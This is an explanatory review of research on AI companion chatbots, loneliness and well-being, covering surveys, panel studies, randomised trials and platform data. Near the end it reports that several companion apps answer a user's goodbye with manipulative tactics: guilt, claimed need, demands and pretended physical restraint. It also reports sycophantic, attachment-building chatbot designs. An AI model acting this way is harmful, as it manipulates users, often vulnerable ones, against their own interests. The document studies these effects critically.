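Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their one main reason for use, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in a few keywords. Among people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one companionable conversation. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%.

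The contrast is real but probably smaller than it looks. According to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the keyword question offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, two of which suggest companionship. The supplement also summarises three of the "emotional support" conversations. In one, the user wants help to carry on a legacy and play a part in an ongoing conflict, which reads like a character in a fantasy story. A classifier that counts such scenes as support-seeking will find a lot of it. Even so, a company that protected only the users who said they had come for companionship would miss many who treat the chatbot as a friend.

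Users with small offline networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The researchers measured network size by asking how many relatives and friends a person could talk to about private matters, which captures isolation more than loneliness. The association was weak (coefficient −0.03, in a model that explained about 3% of the variation), and the researchers detected no link between network size and how intensively people used the chatbots. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to give companionship as their main reason.

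### Well-being, intensity and offline networks

People who used these systems mainly for companionship reported lower well-being on a six-item scale covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The coefficient was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), about the same as the difference between single people and people with partners in the same model. The coefficient was −0.32 when companionship use was identified from keywords and −0.27 when it was identified from chats.

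Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being (coefficient 0.27), but the association disappeared among the people who donated chats. The intensity scale measures time as well as how proud people are to tell others about their chatbots and how many chatbots they feel at ease with, so a high score partly reflects enthusiasm.

Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider when use was intensive. Among users with other main reasons, well-being was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users it was almost unchanged (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Intensive companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones, and the gap was wider because intensive use went with higher well-being in everyone else. The pattern for self-disclosure was more worrying, because companionship users who were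 readier to share personal matters with chatbots reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Both results appeared only when the researchers used people's stated main reason, and not when they used the keywords.

Stanford HAI's account adds that intensive use among people with small offline networks went with poor well-being. The regression in the paper supports this only in a limited sense. Leaving out the background variables, it is

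well-being = 0.51*N* + 0.25*I* − 0.11*N* × *I*

where *N* is network size and *I* is intensity, each in standard deviations from the average. The table applies this to people one standard deviation above or below average on each, and gives their predicted well-being relative to the average user.

| | Light use | Intensive use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small offline network | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
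| Large offline network | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

Intensive users with small networks fall below average, but light users with small networks fall much further below. The paper emphasises that a large network makes less difference to intensive users, and suggests that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The numbers are equally consistent with chatbots partly making up for missing friends. Causation could also run the other way, if isolated people in better spirits have more energy for elaborate role-play.

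For companionship use, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the association with well-being depended on network size (coefficient 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28). Companionship use did not clearly offset or worsen the disadvantage of having few confidants. For the claim that isolated people are more susceptible, this null result matters more than the headline finding about lonely users, although the interval is compatible with a moderate difference in either direction.

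### Which came first?

In panel studies, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, so they can test whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness among people who began equally lonely, and whether loneliness predicts later use among people who began with equal use. Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

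The results depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness is therefore weaker than the evidence that lonely people seek them out. Both could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

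The Stanford team also surveyed 1,182 of its Character.AI users and got answers from 439 of them about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Those who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and to disclose more about themselves later, so some people who had not come for company ended up treating it as a companion. But earlier intensity of use, companionship use and self-disclosure had no significant direct link with later well-being.

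Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect link between chatbot use and lower well-being. People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later. These heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. The indirect associations through later use were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03. More importantly, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, and they had not asked about time with others at the start. They therefore cannot tell whether anyone's social life shrank or whether the heavier users had few friends all along.

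Dropout is a further problem. Nearly 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and those who returned had begun with lower well-being and less intensive use. The researchers adjusted for this, but could only account for differences they had measured.

Even a panel with no dropout could not rule out that events between surveys explain its results. A divorce in March can make someone both lonelier and fonder of a chatbot by June, without either change causing the other. Randomised trials remove this problem because chance decides who uses what.

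### Who develops problematic use

Low well-being is a broad outcome with many causes. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, studied use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life, which is closer to the harm that critics fear. They surveyed 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment a year earlier, in 2024.

Neither loneliness nor a mental-health condition at the start predicted problematic use (correlations of 0.03 and 0.11). Of nine personal characteristics, only age was reliably associated with problematic use, with older participants reporting more problems. Loneliness at follow-up did correlate with problematic use, at 0.29. This could be because problematic use makes people lonely, because recent loneliness drives the use, or because people having a bad week give gloomier answers to every question.

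Motives predicted problematic use more strongly than traits did. Suh and colleagues measured how far people used AI for practical tasks, for entertainment, for social contact or to escape from problems. Each motive predicted problematic use a year later, with standardised coefficients from 0.20 for practical motives to 0.33 for social ones. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the association for social motives, whereas frequency of use accounted for 22%. Using AI to cope in this way accounted for most of the association even for practical motives.

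This suggests, as Suh and colleagues recommend, watching for a drift into emotional use instead of screening people when they sign up. But they measured emotional use only at the follow-up, at the same time as problematic use, so they could not observe the drift. The two measures also overlap. The scale that supplied most of their questions counts turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, and that is nearly the same as using a chatbot to manage one's feelings. Part of the strong association is therefore true by definition. The social motive includes using AI to relieve loneliness, so the study may have found that being lonely matters less than what a lonely person hopes to get from a chatbot.

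Suh and colleagues call their result on personal characteristics inconclusive because, with 114 people, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.21. Loneliness and mental illness could therefore still make a difference. Problematic use was also rare, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. Participants with mental-health conditions, who are especially relevant to the question, were more likely to drop out. Of the 35 participants in the original experiment who did not complete the follow-up, 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who completed it.

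## Randomised trials: does a more engaging system affect vulnerable people more?

The randomised trials so far suggest that engaging chatbot designs have small effects on adults in general. Only a few trials test whether lonely or depressed adults respond more strongly, and they have found no clear difference. Such a difference is harder to show than an overall effect on users.

### The comparison a trial has to make

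Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a neutral or an engaging chatbot and measure their well-being a month later. They can then fit this equation:

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cL* + *dTL*

Here *Y* is well-being at the end, *T* is 1 for the engaging version and 0 for the neutral one, and *L* is how lonely the person was at the start, in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient *b* is the effect of the engaging design on someone of average loneliness, and *c* is the difference in final well-being associated with each standard deviation of loneliness under the neutral design. The interaction, *d*, is how much the design's effect changes with each standard deviation of loneliness, so the claim that lonelier people are more susceptible is a claim about *d*. People can easily mistake *c* for *d*. If lonely participants end the month unhappy, that may only mean that lonely people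 tend to stay unhappy, whichever chatbot they use.

Researchers have to measure loneliness before anyone uses the chatbot, since the chatbot may change it. Because they cannot assign people to be lonely, even a clear statistical interaction would show only that lonely people respond differently. The reason might be depression, poverty or something else that often accompanies loneliness.

A difference in effect between groups is also much harder to detect than an average effect. Suppose the engaging design lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations in lonely people and by 0.1 in everyone else, and half the participants are lonely. The average effect is 0.2, and a trial needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference between the groups is also 0.2, but detecting it takes about 3,100 people, four times as many, because each group's effect is estimated from only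 half the sample and the uncertainty in the two estimates adds up. A trial of 780 would miss the difference about seven times in ten. If only a fifth of the participants are lonely, the required number rises to about 4,900. Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces all these sample sizes by the same proportion.

### Setting how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a numerical scale to vary one kind of engaging design, which they call relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking chatbot shows personality and humour, claims to have feelings and experiences, gradually discloses more about itself and signals that it is invested in the relationship.

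As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely. During a conversation, the model then computes

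*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

where *h* is the original activations, *v* is the vector and *λ* is the dose. The trial used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (very warm). For comparison, the researchers rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.28.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can get a model to stop following its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked the model to change its manner halfway through, models that relied on instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points.

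The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 adults had one session and returned a month later, without talking to the chatbot in between.

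### Liking fell while attachment rose

The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions (doses above 0) with people who had relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, averaged over the month | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
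| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Relying on it or wanting its help between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because participants had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. Over the same period, end-of-week sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

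The data don't fully support the comparison. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad to lose something harmless. Saying goodbye is also an imperfect sign of attachment. 44% of participants chose to spend some of their own time on a farewell, but those with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The findings on health are firmer. The intervals are narrow, so any average effect of four weeks of relationship-seeking AI on participants' mental health, good or bad, was too small to matter.

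Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to maximise immediate ratings would therefore end up close to the level that produced the most attachment, even if it wasn't aiming for attachment.

After a month, people who discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy had improved, while those who discussed their emotions had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity to improve emotional health rather than direct harm, though people were not randomly assigned to the single-session study.

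Some of these effects may come from flattery. On sycophancy tests, the model's score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but the warm versions probably still agreed with participants more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions and nearly as likely to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Most people offered a choice of styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. The paper reports this for users in general.

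### One more person in 23, or in 11

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for how much they liked the chatbot and one for how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They compared its frequency between versions using the number needed to harm:

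NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would be expected to show the pattern. Roughly 25% of people showed it with a relationship-seeking version, compared with 21% with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was larger when the topic of conversation also varied. Roughly 27% of people who discussed their emotions with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with 18% of those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, so one more would be expected to show it for every 11 people.

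"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each line, so a person whose sadness rose by two points while their liking fell by one would count as harmed. Nobody was diagnosed with a disorder. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an increase. For relationship-seeking alone, the *p*-value was 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. The combined result is much stronger (*p* = 0.002) and is closer to how people use companion apps.

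We can't tell from these numbers whether the extra person in 11 is unusually lonely or depressed. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and depression beforehand, but their main regressions use the scores only to adjust for where people started. The regressions allow the effect of relationship-seeking to vary with the topic, the chatbot's memory and, for repeated measures, time, but not with loneliness or depression. The trial is large enough to make this worth testing. Judging by the narrow interval for emotional health, comparing the effect in the lonelier half of participants with the effect in the other half could probably detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The data are public, so other researchers could do the analysis.

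### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested whether some effects depended on people's starting scores. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice instructed to be more responsive and expressive. They also randomly assigned one of three kinds of conversation: personal topics such as gratitude, non-personal topics such as the history of technology, or anything the person liked.

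The engaging voice increased use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. But text produced the most emotional conversations. About 47% of the chatbot's messages were empathetic in text, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. Unlike the steering experiment, the trial therefore does not compare a warm chatbot with a cold one.

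Fang and colleagues report that, after adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely than people with text (by 0.03 points on a four-point scale) and slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.11 points on a five-point scale). These estimates look more precise than they are because the regression, judging by its degrees of freedom (4,896), treated the participants' repeated surveys as answers from about 4,900 different people. In a second model in the same paper, which accounts for the repeated surveys, neither voice differed significantly from text on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use.

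Loneliness fell a little over the four weeks in all conditions, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it might have fallen anyway, for example because of holidays or the time of year. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. However, usage time was not randomly assigned, so the cause could be whatever made them want to talk for longer.

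### Which people fared worse

Fang and colleagues looked for traits associated with bad outcomes. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, as did people who avoided their own emotions. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial became more dependent and reported more problematic use. Women socialised less than men by the end. Loneliness at the start of the trial did not predict later dependence.

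The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. Another reason for caution is that the regression included opinions participants formed during the trial, such as how much they trusted the chatbot. More importantly, these results correspond to *c* in the equation, not *d*. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a person prone to loneliness would have become just as lonely without one.

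In the paper's appendix, the researchers tested whether the engaging voice affected lonelier people differently. For each extra point of starting loneliness, the voice's effect on final loneliness changed by −0.002 points, with a standard error of 0.018. If repeated surveys made that standard error as misleading as possible, the true figure might lie anywhere between about −0.08 and 0.08, which is still small on a four-point scale. The engaging voice therefore did not noticeably increase loneliness more in lonelier people than in others. The effect of conversation topic did not vary significantly with starting loneliness either. But the researchers tested only whether the effect on each outcome varied with that outcome's own starting score, so they did not test whether lonely people became more dependent with the engaging voice, which is closer to what critics fear.

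The clearest interaction with the engaging voice ran against the fear that vulnerable people suffer most from it. People who were already dependent on the chatbot ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. If *D* is a person's initial dependence on the five-point scale, the estimated effect of the engaging voice compared with text is

0.076 − 0.132*D*

That is −0.06 points for someone with the lowest possible score of 1, and −0.32 points for someone with a score of 3. The result would narrowly remain significant even after the strictest correction for repeated surveys. But the researchers took the "initial" measure after participants had used their assigned chatbot for a week, so the voice might have affected it. High scores were also rare (the average was 1.45), so the estimate for a score of 3 depends on few people.

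Results for some other groups were less reassuring. Among people who socialised little at the start, personal conversations led to slightly less socialising than open-ended ones. The effect was about −0.11 points on a five-point scale for someone with a starting score of 1, and almost nothing for someone with an average score. It was barely statistically significant, and correcting for repeated surveys could easily make it non-significant. The largest interaction was between problematic use at the start and non-personal conversation. People who began with more problematic use reported still more of it after a month of non-personal topics than after open-ended talk, while personal topics had the opposite effect. Protections triggered only by emotional conversations would miss this group.

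*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. It also reports two short experiments in which 944 people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. People rated AI support above human support only if they had said beforehand that they preferred AI, even though the AI was equally empathetic to those who had not. A prior trait clearly changed how people experienced the same behaviour, although the trait was a preference and not a vulnerability.

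Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift towards AI also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. A lonely person who turns to a chatbot only because nobody else is available may therefore come to prefer it. However, Shi and colleagues compared the AI with an untrained stranger rather than a friend.

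### Chatbots compared with word games, or with no AI

Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatbot use with a different activity. It assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end. A follow-up four weeks later, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, found the word games more habit-forming than Replika.

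Lonelier participants were no more likely than others to attribute human qualities to Replika (correlation 0.03), but those who started out wanting someone to talk to were (0.40). People who saw Replika as more human also reported larger effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be cause for concern, but the reported effects were mostly positive, and seeing Replika as human was not linked to scores on the social health scale. As in the survey by Suh and colleagues, what people wanted from the chatbot predicted more than how lonely they were. The chatbot group had only 78 people, so a comparison between its more and less vulnerable halves could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

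Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used a browser extension to block AI assistants for existing ChatGPT users, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues for help instead.

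The benefit was no larger for people who had used AI for more hours a day, but it was larger for those who had held an account longer. The main analysis does not test whether lonelier people gained more, and the trial was sized to detect an average effect of 0.3, three times the one it found. It also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users, who might have benefited most or found the two weeks hardest. Participants knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), so there is some doubt about even the small average effect.

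### Trials that found a benefit

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. This is compatible with the null result for Replika, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is three weeks later. The mood gains from relationship-seeking AI similarly faded with repeated use.

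Some of the best results come from chatbots built to treat a problem. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot on adults with mental health problems, and depressive symptoms fell more among its users than among people on a waiting list. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single chatbot session with questionnaires alone among adults who had been through a breakup, and reported a lasting fall in distress. These trials show that vulnerable people can benefit from a chatbot with a specific aim. They enrolled only people with a problem to treat, so they cannot show whether vulnerable people respond more strongly than others. They also provide little evidence about companion apps whose makers profit from longer use.

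*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial at several universities that included people with a range of starting conditions. Users of the well-being app Flourish improved on measures such as resilience and belonging. The researchers tested whether the effects depended on demographics or on mental health at the start, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Even these beneficial effects did not clearly vary with vulnerability, although an app designed to help people in distress might be expected to help them most.

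### Adolescents and people in crisis

The steering, Replika, and MIT and OpenAI trials included only adults. The youngest age group in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 18 to 25 and had 93 people. These trials therefore don't show how a more engaging design affects a 14-year-old, and the adult results are a poor substitute because younger adolescents are more inclined to see a chatbot as human.

Practical obstacles explain part of the gap. Several teams recruited through Prolific, an online panel of adults. Research on minors usually needs a parent's consent, and asking for it could reveal chatbot use that a teenager has kept private. An ethics committee would also have good reason to refuse a trial that gives teenagers a chatbot designed to make them attached. It might accept a trial that randomly assigns teenagers who already use a companion chatbot to keep it unchanged or switch to a less relationship-seeking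 version. If such a trial had enough participants of different ages and measured their loneliness and depression before the change, it could test susceptibility in all three groups at once.

Trials of this size also cannot measure rare but severe harms. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, a trial of 2,028 people would include about three such users. A design could be very dangerous for those three without noticeably changing the average result across all participants.

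The table lists what each trial compared across different kinds of people.

| Trial | Group | Interaction tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | None with loneliness or depression in the main analysis | More attachment on average, no change in mental health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Engaging voice or text, by starting loneliness | No detectable difference in later loneliness |
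| Fang and colleagues | Same | Engaging voice or text, by early dependence | More dependent people ended less dependent with the voice |
| Fang and colleagues | Same | Personal or open-ended topics, by starting socialising | Less sociable people socialised slightly less after personal topics (weak evidence) |
| Fang and colleagues | Same | Non-personal or open-ended topics, by early problematic use | Problematic use rose more in people who already had it |
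| Shi and colleagues | 944 people in two short experiments | AI or human partner, by prior choice | Only people who had chosen AI rated it above a human |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults who finished | Loneliness and desire for company as predictors of seeing the chatbot as human | Desire for company predicted it, loneliness did not |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | Two-week or one-day break, by daily use and by age of account | No difference by daily use, larger benefit for older accounts |
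| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Participants at several universities | Well-being app or control, by starting mental health | No significant difference after correction |

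## Observation of deployed systems: platform data, donated chats and test accounts

Trials of a few thousand adults can miss behaviour that few users show. To find it, researchers study chatbots that people already use, by analysing company logs, collecting chats that users donate or opening test accounts. They have found that a small group of users accounts for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, that several companion apps pressure users who say goodbye, and that companion apps often failed simulated teenagers in a crisis. The evidence that chatbots treat vulnerable users differently from others is much weaker.

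### A small group with many emotional conversations

Phang and colleagues ran OpenAI's EmoClassifiersV1 on more than three million ChatGPT conversations, beginning in late 2024. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. Each day, they identified the 1,000 people who used voice messages most, added them to a group of "power users", and tracked them for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice mode users.

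Power users triggered every classifier more often than random users did, and triggered some classifiers, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. The groups differed less in their 4,076 replies to a short survey. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. Voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices, but the survey was an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw the survey.

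The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for loneliness may not be the same people as the top tenth for dependence. Each top tenth is also drawn from very heavy voice users, not from all ChatGPT users.

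Heavy use is a poor measure of vulnerability. Phang and colleagues had no depression or loneliness scores for these users, and chose power users because they assumed that heavy use and emotional use go together. Someone who practises Spanish aloud for three hours a day would count as a power user, but a depressed person who types for ten minutes every night would not. In the paired trial, participants who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more, which suggests some link between loneliness and emotional use. Most power users, however, showed little sign of emotional use.

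Among the power users with at least 14 days of use, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell over time for most, but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour had caused the rise or something had gone wrong in these people's lives.

People who considered ChatGPT a friend also tended to receive more pet names from it. ChatGPT may have been matching the affectionate tone of their messages rather than treating them differently from other users. A fairer test would compare a chatbot's replies when vulnerable people and others send the same kind of message.

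### Do vulnerable users get different replies?

Chu and colleagues made this comparison using about 47,000 individual messages from users and chatbots. The Character.AI and Replika conversations were donated by 92 users. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that researchers had built on that model, with a memory of earlier sessions and minimal instructions. The results may not hold for ChatGPT, the product that most people use, because it is a different system from this chatbot. All the users were adults.

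The researchers sorted users' messages into distress with an outside cause (such as a death or a demanding boss), distress from within (such as hopelessness), requests for help, statements of belief, and everything else. They sorted replies into seven types: pushback, boundaries or referrals; expressions of care; advice; follow-up questions; validation of feelings; agreement with a belief; and everything else. A Gemini model labelled each message using up to four earlier ones as context, and its labels matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. The model gave each reply only one label, for its main purpose, so a reply that mostly gave advice but ended with a question would count as advice.

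To compare the chatbots' habits, Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it:

1. Turn each conversation into a sequence of message and reply types, such as "outside distress, advice, request for help, advice".
2. Estimate how often each type of reply to each type of message leads to each type of next message.
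3. Assign a reward to each of the 35 combinations of message and reply, and calculate *Q*, which is that reward plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow.
4. Work out how often a system with these rewards would choose each reply, and adjust the rewards until its predicted behaviour matches the real conversations.

The fourth step uses the formula

π(*a*|*s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *b*)

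where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of reply *a* to message type *s*, and the sum runs over all seven types of reply *b*. The higher a reply's *Q*, the more often the system chooses it. To see how much chance affected the results, the researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the transcripts.

For common types of message, the resulting probabilities nearly match how often each reply occurred. The method mainly helps with rare types, where raw counts are unreliable. Despite the method's name, the reward it recovers is not the one a company used in training. A model trained on user ratings and a model following written instructions would have the same estimated reward if they gave the same replies in the same conversations. Chu and colleagues accept that their estimates describe how a system responds but not why.

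One study split each chatbot's users into high-risk and low-risk groups by depression, anxiety and loneliness. Among GPT-4.1 users, the average PHQ-9 depression score was about 15 in the high-risk group and 4 in the low-risk group. When users described distress with an external cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask high-risk users a follow-up question than low-risk users. Replika was 26 points more likely to ask high-risk users a follow-up question when they expressed distress with an internal cause, and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs. Character.AI's replies to distress did not differ significantly between the groups.

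These results are exploratory. Chu and colleagues could test 518 differences between groups of users or conversations, and if none were real, about 26 would pass an uncorrected 5% significance test by chance. The finding about Replika's extra questions passed only that test. The other two differences also passed a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, but neither passed the strictest correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding.

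Only five differences passed the strictest correction, and all were between conversation topics rather than between types of user. For example, GPT-4.1 expressed more care in conversations about emotional problems than in casual ones, even when replying to neutral messages. Character.AI gave less advice in personal conversations than in those mostly about coding. Any responsive system should adapt to the topic in this way.

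It is also unclear which kind of treatment is worse. Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as good support because they help a distressed person think a problem through instead of brooding on it. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* criticises such questions as a way to keep teenagers talking when the chatbot should be sending them to a person who can help. If Chu and colleagues are right, high-risk users got better support from Replika than from GPT-4.1. If Common Sense Media is right, GPT-4.1's responses were appropriately restrained, while Replika's prolonged conversations with the people who most needed to leave. Replika's lower rate of agreement fits the more favourable view of it, since a system that exploited these users through flattery would presumably agree with them more. Researchers would need to know what happened to the users afterwards to settle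 the question.

The data have further weaknesses. More than half of the turns came from 47 Replika transcripts, and most of those turns came from a few very long transcripts. High-risk users may also describe worse events than other users do, even when their messages are all classed as distress with an outside cause.

The evidence that GPT-4.1's replies changed over the four weeks is somewhat stronger. When a user's distress had an outside cause, the probability that the model asked a follow-up question fell by about 6.5 percentage points a week. A simple count of replies showed the same decline, and the mix of users' messages did not change detectably. When the distress came from within, the probability fell by an estimated 8 points or so a week, but the simple count did not confirm this. By the end, GPT-4.1 also set boundaries and referred people elsewhere more often. The study gives no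 sign that anyone retrained the model during those weeks, so its growing memory of each user is a more likely cause than optimisation on users' reactions.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A company that profits from long sessions has a reason to delay users' exits. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps reply when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, chatting casually for four exchanges before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found no manipulative replies from the well-being app Flourish.

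The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The table combines the results. The shares total more than 100% because a reply could contain more than one tactic. The table omits a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3%.

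| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Saying that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
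| Pretending to hold the user back physically | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

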